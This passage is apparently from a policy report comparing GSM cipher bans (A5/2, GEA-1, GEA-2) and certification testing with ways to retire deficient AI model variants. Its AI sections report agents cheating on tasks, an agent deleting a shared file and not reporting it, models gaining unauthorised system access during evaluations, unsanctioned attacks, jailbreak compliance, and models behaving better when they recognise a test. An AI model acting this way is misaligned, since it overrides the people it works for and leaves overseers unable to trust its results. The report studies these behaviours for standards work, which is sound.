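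The strongest defence of the delay is that nobody could complete the change alone. Operators with only A5/2 needed permission to use A5/1, and then new software in their base stations. Manufacturers sold phones to operators and had reason to include what those operators asked for. 3GPP could write rules for phones but had left the networks to GSMA, which could only urge its members to act. The industry also had to avoid producing phones that could not connect. These problems took up some of the four years. The 1999 attack also came before the export agreement that gave A5/2 operators an alternative.

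Yet GSMA's argument of September 2006 weakens this defence. If having no encryption was better than using A5/2, manufacturers had no need to wait for networks to upgrade. They could have removed the cipher as soon as they could change their software, and their phones would have connected to A5/2 networks without encryption. The argument did not depend on events after 2004, so GSMA could have made it when it first proposed the withdrawal. In that paper, GSMA instead assumed that networks would upgrade in time.

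The charge of negligence also fits some periods better than others. SA3 and the plenary dealt with Release 6 about as quickly as their procedures allowed. They then left the older releases unchanged for fifteen months, although T2 had pointed out the gap in August 2004. Operators with access to A5/1 had even less excuse for still using A5/2 in mid-2006, especially since GSMA considered the upgrade minor. Negligence is harder to judge for operators that had depended on export permission, because they took no part in the standards work and the records contain almost nothing about when they received A5/1 or what the change cost them.

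GSMA had chosen withdrawal over the technical repairs because it expected withdrawal to be much faster. Withdrawal took three years and four months from the proposal to the ban on the older releases, slightly longer than operators' average estimate for improving GSM's security. The improvements might also have taken longer than estimated. But while the industry was removing A5/2, SA3 had postponed the work on separating the keys, which would have protected phones against the next weak cipher.

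## How the ban was enforced, and why the later ban on GEA-1 was not

3GPP could forbid A5/2, but it could not fine a manufacturer or take a phone off the market. The pressure to comply came from operators, who wanted phones certified by schemes that tested them against 3GPP's specifications. This worked only where a scheme had a test for the rule. In 2013, 3GPP banned a second weak cipher, GEA-1, but manufacturers kept building it into phones for years. GCF, the larger certification scheme, had no test for it until 2021.

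### How certification gave the ban force

When European regulators stopped checking how phones worked with networks, operators first tried to set up a replacement through GSMA. According to GCF's *A Foundation for the Future* (2024), complexity and high costs hampered the attempt. Some manufacturers were glad to be free of compulsory testing and resisted a new scheme. They later accepted one because a shared certificate let them test a phone once instead of once per operator. It also let operators do less acceptance testing of their own, a benefit that GCF (2015) continued to advertise. In its 1999 programme document, GCF, then called the GSM Certification Forum, offered worldwide recognition of its results.

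Nokia and Motorola were the only brands to certify phones with GCF in 2000, with 12 devices between them. By 2004 the annual total had risen to nearly 120, but five brands had obtained more than two-thirds of all certificates since the start. A new test could therefore affect a large part of the market through a few firms.

Operators often pushed for more tests, while manufacturers wanted to test only features defined in the core specifications. GCF resolved these disputes by checking that each test corresponded to a requirement in a core specification. Manufacturers could have objected to a test for A5/2 if 3GPP had only advised against the cipher, but they had little ground to object once 3GPP prohibited it.

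GSMA had tried to use certification to improve security before. While it was planning the move to A5/3, its security group asked in a letter, *A5/3 introduction*, for support in adding a test to GCF's programme. The test concerned the warning that some phones display for unencrypted calls.

### Testing that a cipher is absent

Most certification tests check that a phone can do something, so they do not reveal a cipher that should have been removed. Somebody has to look for it deliberately. A phone with the extra cipher connects normally, and the network picks a better one from the phone's list. Customers notice nothing and do not complain, so operators have no reason to send the phone back.

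A ban on a cipher is fairly easy to enforce, because a laboratory with a simulated network can read a phone's own list of ciphers and fail the phone if the list includes a forbidden one.

SA3 does not seem to have planned such a test when it wrote the first ban. The change request form has a space for other affected specifications, including test specifications, but 3GPP listed none on the form for the 2004 ban. GSMA endorsed GCF's proposed tests in September 2006, almost two years later. Until then, apparently no certification test checked whether Release 6 phones complied with the ban.

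The existing certification tests may even have discouraged manufacturers from complying with the ban. According to Osmocom, GSMA reported in July 2007 that "the testing regimes have been modified to support" phones without A5/2, which suggests that such phones could previously have had trouble getting certified. The report does not establish that the tests had also begun to reject phones with A5/2.

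That same month, SA3 wrote to the certification schemes, GCF and PTCRB. 3GPP lists the letter, "Clarification regarding terminal certification and A5/2 removal", directly after the change requests that banned the cipher in older releases. Both schemes replied in time for the September plenary in Riga. 3GPP (2007) recorded the letter and the two replies as "noted", which means that the meeting received them without approving them.

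The exchange shows that SA3 saw certification as part of the withdrawal, and that both schemes replied. But 3GPP's list gives only titles and outcomes, so it does not show whether either scheme had agreed to reject phones with A5/2. The replies may have prompted the plenary to revise the wording of the ban at that meeting, but the list does not connect the two.

Manufacturers largely ignored the 2004 clause's other main requirement, support for A5/3. According to Osmocom, SA3 heard in January 2009, more than four years after 3GPP made the cipher mandatory, that recent meetings with manufacturers had discussed "forthcoming tests to check A5/3 functions". Later that year, ten handsets from seven manufacturers passed a trial of A5/3 on a live network in Switzerland.

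This supports the idea that manufacturers attend to the rules that certification checks, but there are other explanations. Removing a cipher is easier than adding one, and phones could not use A5/3 until base stations supported it too.

### Operators' own equipment

GCF and PTCRB certify phones, so they had no power over the networks that still used A5/2. GSMA could only try to persuade the operators. It could identify which ones still used the cipher from a database of roaming information that, according to Osmocom, includes the ciphers each operator uses. Only GSMA members can consult the database.

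GSMA's written advice on ciphers does not bind operators either. In the 2022 edition, GSMA recommends conformance tests to check that manufacturers have removed compromised ciphers from phones, but it cannot require these tests.

Persuasion has worked very slowly against COMP128-1, an early algorithm that SIM cards use to prove a subscriber's identity to the network. Researchers broke it in 1998. GSMA's security group was still working on its withdrawal in November 2009, when it was causing problems for "many operators". In 2022 GSMA was still telling any operator that used COMP128-1 to phase it out as soon as possible. Each operator chooses the algorithm for its own SIM cards and network, so a phone's certificate doesn't affect that choice.

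### The ban on GEA-1

GEA-1 encrypts data on GPRS, the mobile data service of GSM networks. Its early history resembles that of A5/2. ETSI's cipher specialists designed it in 1998 to be "generally exportable", and its evaluators concluded that it gave adequate protection against eavesdropping. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that GEA-1 provides only 40 bits of security although its key has 64 bits, so an attacker has about 17 million times less work than the key length suggests. The researchers thought the weakness very unlikely to be an accident and attributed it to export rules.

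When SA3 banned A5/2 from new phones in 2004, it used the same change request to make another export-grade cipher, GEA-1, mandatory, along with GEA-2, GEA-3 and an unencrypted mode. SA3 explained on the form that it was making the support of algorithms already in phones "more explicit".

In 2011, Karsten Nohl and his colleague Melette demonstrated the first public attack on GEA-1 on stage at a hacker camp in less than 15 minutes. Nohl had released the A5/1 tables two years earlier. Beierle and colleagues note that the details of the GEA-1 attack never became available.

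SA3 agreed on two changes concerning GEA-1 in early 2013, and the plenary approved both in March. For Release 11, 3GPP adopted a "warning regarding GEA1 support in mobile stations" and classified it as a correction. For Release 12, it prohibited the cipher and classified the change as a functional modification. As with A5/2, 3GPP was stricter with the newer release. But it had eventually banned A5/2 in three older releases too, and by October 2013 its database contained no such change on GEA-1 for Release 10 or earlier.

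### What researchers found in phones

Beierle and colleagues checked whether manufacturers had followed the ban on GEA-1. They set up their own GPRS network with Osmocom's open-source software, added support for GEA-1 and GEA-2, and tested a range of phones. The cipher is part of a phone's baseband, the chip that handles its radio connection, so they included phones with chips from several makers. Every phone they tested supported GEA-1, and they published details of six.

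| Phone | Year | Baseband maker |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei P9 lite | 2016 | HiSilicon |
| Apple iPhone 8 | 2017 | Intel |
| Apple iPhone XR | 2018 | Intel |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 2018 | Samsung |
| Nokia 3.1 | 2018 | MediaTek |
| OnePlus 6T | 2018 | Qualcomm |

Six phones are a small sample, but their chips came from five companies, so an oversight at one supplier cannot explain the result. The phones also date from three to five years after the ban, so manufacturers had time to change their designs.

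The researchers wrote that the phones were "clearly disrespecting the specification". In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), one of them, David Rupprecht, blamed the manufacturers for "not following the standard properly". This may be slightly too strong, because the prohibition applied only to phones built to Release 12 or later. Those built to Release 11 had only the warning. Beierle and colleagues give the year of each phone but not which release it was built to. The accusation is probably fair for the more expensive models of 2017 and 2018, which were likely to follow recent releases, but it is less certain for the cheaper ones. Either way, the 2013 decision had not removed GEA-1 from new phones.

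Operators had little use for GEA-1 by then. Beierle and colleagues cite a study of 100 operators worldwide, in which 58 gave priority to GEA-3, 38 to no encryption, four to GEA-2 and none to GEA-1. Demand from operators, which had kept A5/2 in some phones in 2006, is therefore unlikely to explain why a 2018 phone still included GEA-1, and the manufacturers probably just never removed it.

Like A5/2, GEA-1 put a phone at risk even if the network operator used a stronger cipher. The Bochum team considered the threat to users small by 2021, because most data travelled over 4G and had another layer of encryption. Some information, such as the names of the websites a person visited, could still leak.

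### How GEA-1 got its test

Before publishing, the researchers reported their findings to GSMA and ETSI through the two organisations' disclosure programmes. GSMA informed the baseband makers, phone manufacturers and Google, and approached GCF. GCF then added two test cases to its certification criteria to check that a phone does not support GEA-1. One is a laboratory test from a 3GPP test specification, and the other is a field trial from a GSMA test document.

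The tests became available in January 2021, almost eight years after the ban and five months before the paper appeared online. GCF therefore acted on the private report, before any publicity. The same industry bodies could presumably have introduced a test in 2013, since the specification already contained the prohibition GCF needed as a basis for one.

The new tests apply to phones that manufacturers submit for certification. Phones already on sale or in use depend on software updates, and the researchers contacted manufacturers early partly to give them time to prepare the updates. The 2021 findings were too early to show whether the tests or the updates had worked.

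### How much the missing test explains

The bans on A5/2 and GEA-1 are unusually well suited to comparison because SA3 wrote both into the same specification, and ETSI's specialists had designed both ciphers with export controls in mind. The table shows how the two withdrawals differed.

| | A5/2 | GEA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of weakness | Published attacks in 1999 and 2003 | Stage demonstration in 2011; full analysis in 2021 |
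| First prohibition | December 2004, for Release 6 | March 2013, for Release 12 |
| Earlier releases | Recommendation in 2006, ban in 2007 | Warning for Release 11 |
| Test for absence | GCF proposal by September 2006 | Available from January 2021 |
| Evidence from phones | GSMA reported phones without it in July 2007 | Present in every phone tested, including models from 2018 |

Certification plausibly explains why the two bans had different outcomes. A manufacturer that left GEA-1 in a phone after 2013 would not have failed a test or been refused a certificate, and its operator customers would not have noticed. To comply, it would have had to read the new clause and act on it unprompted, and none of the five baseband makers appears to have done so.

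But GSMA also put far more effort into removing A5/2, campaigning among operators and manufacturers for years. The attack on A5/2 was public, while the industry had only seen a demonstration of an attack on GEA-1, without published details. GPRS was also becoming less important as operators built faster networks, so manufacturers may have paid little attention to changes in its specification. Any of these differences could have affected compliance, whether or not there was a test.

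The evidence is also much better for GEA-1 than for A5/2. Independent researchers checked phones for GEA-1 several years after the ban. The main evidence for A5/2 is GSMA's statement that phones without the cipher were "emerging", which does not show how many manufacturers had removed it or how soon the rest followed. Because it is also unclear when GCF began to reject phones with A5/2, comparing the two bans cannot show that a test made the A5/2 ban succeed.

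The GEA-1 case alone supports the more limited conclusion that manufacturers do not reliably follow a prohibition when nobody checks. The neglect of A5/3 after 2004 also supports this conclusion. The added effect of a test is harder to judge, because GSMA was campaigning against A5/2 during the work on certification.

A certificate also matters less if customers don't buy their phones through an operator. GCF acknowledges that the market is moving away from operators towards shops and internet sales, although its membership has continued to grow.

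### The ban on GEA-2

Beierle and colleagues also wanted 3GPP to withdraw GEA-2, which phones still had to support. ETSI had introduced this cipher about a year after GEA-1, when looser export controls allowed an improved design. The researchers found no sign of a deliberate weakness in GEA-2, but they found that it fell well short of the security its 64-bit key should provide. It was still harder to break in practice than GEA-1.

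They expected a change to the specification to take longer than the new tests, because several parties would have to agree. But 3GPP approved the "Removal of GEA2 due to security concerns" in June 2021, the month their paper came out. The Release 16 edition of 3GPP's *Security related network functions* (2021) prohibits phones from supporting GEA-1 or GEA-2 and requires them to support GEA-3 and the unencrypted mode.

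3GPP again treated older editions of its standards more leniently. According to GSMA, 3GPP strongly discourages GEA-2 in phones from Release 11 onwards but prohibits it only from Release 16. A manufacturer could therefore keep the cipher in a new Release 15 phone without breaking the ban.

The Release 16 document also contains an annex that still requires A5/2 in some phones, more than sixteen years after 3GPP first prohibited the cipher in another part of the same specification. SA3 had evidently not removed every reference to A5/2. The annex covers a cordless telephone system in which a mobile phone makes calls through a private base unit connected to the fixed network. It applies only to equipment that supports this system, so it may have little practical effect.

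The tests that GCF introduced in January 2021 check only for the GPRS cipher GEA-1, which was already banned. 3GPP did not ban GEA-2 until that June, so certification could not have covered it earlier. Checking that phones lack GEA-2 would require another test case, which both GCF's operators and its manufacturers would have to support.

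## What would count as a known-deficient AI model

3GPP could ban A5/2 in nine words because every manufacturer knew exactly what it was. A body that wanted to ban deficient AI models would first have to define "deficient". A model variant can have weak safeguards because its developer switched some off for selected users, because a defect came to light after release, or because somebody else altered a copy. These cases need different evidence, and a rule that suits one could do harm in another.

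### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

The closest AI equivalent to an export cipher is a model variant that a developer deliberately supplies with fewer safeguards. As with A5/2, the maker knows about the difference and decides who gets which version.

Developers protect a model in two layers. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add separate software, such as a classifier, that screens its inputs and outputs. Some government testers get access without the second layer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, compared a Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards disabled, though the public versions keep them. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*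 (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes similar access to three OpenAI models.

These testers are not paying customers, but the same questions would apply to a security company that bought the same access. Both versions may also have identical weights, in which case withdrawing the weaker one just means switching the safeguards back on.

The weak A5/2 cipher went to countries that Western governments trusted less, and it exposed the people who used it. Developers, by contrast, give models with fewer safeguards to the users they trust most, and those models mainly endanger other people.

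An obvious objection to banning such variants is that vetted users have good reasons to want them. CAISI disabled the safeguards "to reduce refusals and enable measurement of maximal capabilities". A tester who gets only refusals cannot find out how dangerous a model would be in the hands of someone who got past them. UK AISI had a related reason when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would launch attacks nobody had asked for. OpenAI's classifiers are meant to block such attacks, so leaving them on would have hidden what the model attempted. People who defend computer networks also need to study attacks.

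This objection is largely right. A5/2 had no comparable defence, since a weak cipher gave the subscriber no benefit. Banning every variant with fewer safeguards would also hamper the testing needed to establish that a model is deficient.

But a variant used for a legitimate purpose can still affect outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its public releases. The evaluators had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them real access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious, so such accidents seem to be rare. The safeguards might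 not have prevented these four cases either.

A workable rule would therefore limit who may use such a variant and in what environment, and would treat the variant as deficient only outside those limits. The GSM operators' association tried something similar in 1993 when it tied ciphers to countries, but A5/2 ended up in phones everywhere because phones had to work abroad. A model that runs on its developer's servers is easier to confine, because the developer can limit the reduced safeguards to particular accounts.

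### Defects found after release

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is a recent example of a released model with a documented defect. The evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Gray Swan's figure for a later Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, is 8.0%.

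This fits the comparative definition of a known-deficient variant well, since the same developer has a successor with much less of the problem. But a standards body could not assume that newer models are safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the new model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so the successor is the deficient one on that measure. Models of the same generation can also differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

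For some defects, there is no better model to compare against. According to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that its investigators had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks. That may well be a more serious problem than cheating on office tasks, but a comparative rule like the A5/2 ban would not cover it, because the safeguards of all four products failed.

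### Copies altered by other people

R1 1776 is a mild example of an altered open-weight model. The search company Perplexity released it in February 2025 after retraining DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Other people publish copies of open-weight models that they have altered to stop refusing dangerous requests.

R1 1776 shows why a ban on copies with "safeguards removed" would need to define that phrase carefully. Perplexity made the model by removing refusals that the original developer had added. But CAISI counts political censorship as a shortcoming of Chinese models, so by its measure the altered copy could be better than the original. A standard would have to list the protections that matter, such as refusals to help with weapons, and allow others to be removed.

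In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist ordinary prompts. It did not test altered copies, so it treated its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models has made this limit on developers' control more pressing.

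It is often easy to prove that a copy lacks safeguards, because its publisher advertises this. It is harder to decide who should be responsible for the copy, since the original developer did not make it. Identifying derivatives that inherit a defect by accident is harder still.

### A limit on a rate

A phone's list of ciphers shows whether it supports A5/2. A developer can also answer yes or no when asked whether it has switched off a classifier. But the evidence for a defect found after release is usually a failure rate on a test that somebody chose.

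Gray Swan's cheating test runs each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments. Faisal describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if, for example, the agent tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should have respected. It averages the results over the scenarios.

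Suppose that a standards body set a limit of 5%, a figure invented for this example. A measured rate is only an estimate, because another set of runs would come out slightly differently. To be 95% confident that a model is on one side of the limit, a tester needs roughly this many independent runs:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − L)²

Here p is the measured rate, L is the limit, and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. For Claude Fable 5.2, with a rate of 4.1%, this gives 3.84 × 0.041 × 0.959 / 0.009², or about 1,900 runs. For Gemini 4 Neon, it gives 3.84 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.03², or about 310 runs. Most of the difference arises because the distance to the limit is squared, so halving it requires about four times as many runs.

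| Model | Cheating rate | Distance from the limit | Independent runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4.2 points | about 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.9 points | about 1,900 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3.0 points | about 310 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 57.8 points | fewer than 10 |

The formula is unreliable when there are very few runs or the rate is close to zero, so the top and bottom rows use an exact calculation.

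These figures are also optimistic. If Fable's true rate is 4.1%, a new set of 1,900 runs will give a higher rate about half the time, and the tester then can't rule out 5%. To have an 80% chance of ruling it out, the tester needs about twice as many runs.

Gray Swan reports a score of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. The 5% limit falls inside that interval, so a rule that banned models shown to be above 5% would allow Opus 5.5, while a rule that required developers to show a rate below 5% would exclude it. The standards body would have to choose between these rules before testing began, and its choice could matter as much as the limit.

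The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario are not. A model that cheats on a scenario once is likely to cheat on it again, so repeating that scenario adds less information than trying a new one. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ (rho) measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical outcomes.

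If ρ is 0.1, another invented figure, and each scenario is run five times, the multiplier is 1.4. A tester would then need about 2,600 runs of Fable, spread over more than 500 scenarios. Repeating Gray Swan's 25 scenarios more often would not be enough, because at that ρ they can never provide more information than 250 independent runs, which is too few even for Gemini 4 Neon.

A standards body could avoid this difficulty by applying the limit only to a fixed set of scenarios. Testers could then determine whether a model had passed by running those scenarios enough times. But developers could tune their models to the scenarios, and a pass would reveal little about how the model behaved on other tasks.

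### What the test leaves out

More runs reduce sampling error, but they cannot show whether the test measures the right thing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher posting as peralice reported cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark, still in development. Gray Swan's estimate was 4.1% for both models. Both would therefore pass the invented limit on Gray Swan's estimates but fail it on peralice's.

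Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas A5/2 was equally weak in the laboratory and in use. In a scenario designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These were quick experiments, and peralice calls them tentative, but Anthropic has found related behaviour in a sister model, Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, awareness of being tested appeared to influence something the model chose to do. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

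The definition of cheating can be disputed too. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which one of OpenAI's Astra models had to play chess in a test of its "ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang specified that the model's ability meant its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts. That is a small sample, but the change is too large to be chance. A developer whose model failed such a test could reasonably argue that the instructions were at fault.

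Someone also has to decide which runs count, which requires software when there are thousands of transcripts. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes its counts as detections by its current tool rather than "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

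Records of real use would avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading oversight, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. The sessions came from a public collection and from the research organisation Transluce's own work, but developers and their customers hold most other records of this kind. People also give different models different tasks, so a comparison between models could easily be unfair.

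Finally, a model can do badly on one safety test and well on another. Google's newest Gemini models did much worse than OpenAI's best on cheating, but they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A5/1 was a better cipher than A5/2 for anyone who could use both, but with AI models, a standards body might have to decide which defect was worse before choosing which variant to retire.

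### CAISI's findings on Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations come closest to official findings of weakness in particular AI models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. It ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights and did not test the company's online service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

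When CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole login details.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so R1 and V3.1 would be the first candidates for withdrawal under the comparative definition. CAISI instead made its headline comparison with American products, which is more useful for a buyer choosing between suppliers than for a rule about retiring variants.

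Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more mixed. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Some of these tests were small. CAISI used 30 malicious hacking requests, so even a model that refused all of them could have a true failure rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence.

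For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as offered to the public, including any extra classifiers, and the Chinese models without added protection. This fairly represents what happens when a company downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it without adding safeguards. But some of the American advantage may come from the classifiers rather than the models themselves. CAISI acknowledged that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results.

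Other CAISI evaluations would be less useful to a standards body that wanted to ban unsafe variants. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost, and put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. In July, CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A low cyberattack score is a weakness in a product, but it may make the model safer.

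CAISI has also changed its tests. When CAISI measured political censorship in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek and warned readers not to compare the scores with those in its DeepSeek report. Improving a test is sensible, but each revision would change what a fixed limit on scores means.

The most serious criticism concerns CAISI's independence. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News ran the story as *AP sources* (2026), and ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the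 centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

This gives a Chinese developer grounds to reject the 94% finding as trade policy, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. Some American politicians also go further than the test results. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment and warned that their security properties may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", which implies that even a good test result would not clear a Chinese model.

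### Whether any finding could win agreement

The 2003 paper on A5/2 had advantages that no test of an AI model is likely to match. Other cryptographers could check its reasoning against an exact description of the cipher. Its result applied to every phone with A5/2, and nobody had to decide how much weakness was too much. Because phones used the same key for A5/2 and for stronger ciphers, the result also gave operators with stronger ciphers a reason to act.

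A defect in one company's AI model does not usually weaken a competitor's model, so rival developers have less need to act than the GSM operators did. They could also gain customers from a ban, which would make their support for one easy to get but not very convincing.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which means a developer who disputes a result cannot rerun the test in full. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

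Several testers, each with its own private scenarios, could make a finding harder to dismiss. They would need to commit to their methods before seeing any results, as CAISI did with the benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If they all found that one variant cheated in most runs while its successor rarely did, sampling error would no longer be a plausible explanation. Google could still argue that the scenarios did not resemble real work, but it would have little reason to defend Gemini 3.8 Flash if customers could move to a better model at a similar price.

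People are much less likely to agree about a model like Fable 5.2, which is close to the invented limit and changes its behaviour when told about a test. A standards body could avoid many disputes by setting its limit well above the rates of the better models, so that only extreme cases exceeded it. It could also rely on a developer's own admission of a defect, like the one OpenAI made when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

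## Which standards bodies could write such a rule for AI

Even if testers agreed that a model variant was deficient, somebody would have to write the rule that retired it. Standards bodies, government agencies and industry groups already publish guidance for AI developers, and several of their documents address the end of a model's life. These mostly cover how to retire a model once its developer has decided to do so, whereas the A5/2 ban took that decision away from the manufacturer.

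### Why manufacturers followed 3GPP

A GSM phone had to work on any operator's network, at home and abroad, so phones and base stations had to follow the same detailed specification for radio signals, messages and ciphers. 3GPP had no legal power to make manufacturers follow it. But a manufacturer that ignored it risked making phones that could not connect, which operators would not have bought, so manufacturers had to follow most of it.

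Interoperability, though, gives manufacturers a reason to include ciphers that networks need, such as A5/1, but no reason to remove ones that networks don't need, such as GEA-1. The need to connect explains why manufacturers read 3GPP's specifications and helped to write them, but it could not make them remove A5/2.

A phone manufacturer that lost an argument in SA3 also could not turn to a rival body for a more convenient GSM specification, whereas an AI developer that dislikes one standard can follow another or follow none.

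### The candidates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and company experts take part through them. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A single determined company cannot hold up a decision, as it can in 3GPP, but the companies that would have to carry out the decision make no commitment to do so.

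The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, describes the standard's treatment of design and testing as "process-level requirements" with controls that an organisation can select. Auditors certify the organisation, not its models, so a developer could keep its certificate while offering a model with a known defect, as long as it followed its own procedures for dealing with the defect. Another of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 22989, includes "retirement" among the stages of an AI system's life, but this does not determine when a system should be retired.

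Europe's equivalent is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, which is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The committee wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first in support of the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

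A company that follows EN 18286 can presume that it meets the Act's requirement for a quality management system. This gives EN 18286 more weight in Europe than ISO/IEC 42001 has, but the standard is still about how a provider runs its business. The requirement applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, not to developers of general-purpose models as such.

JTC 21 has been under pressure to finish its work. In autumn 2025 the governing board allowed it to publish drafts without a formal vote if the earlier public enquiry went well, and asked it to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. The board also postponed any new proposal outside the Commission's request until the committee had dealt with the enquiry comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This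 would probably have delayed a proposal to retire deficient models.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies dominate the writing of EU AI standards and outnumber independent experts. Of 143 JTC 21 members it examined, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to the summary *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Company experts also dominated the GSM work, and they still banned A5/2. But the phone makers in SA3 worked alongside their customers, the operators, whose commercial interests sometimes conflicted with theirs.

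ETSI, a 3GPP partner that companies can join directly, comes closest to writing requirements for models themselves. Its security committee issued a technical specification in April 2025, and national standards bodies then approved a revised text as a European standard, EN 304 223, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains many provisions that use "shall", the standard term for a requirement, and a companion document explains how to assess compliance.

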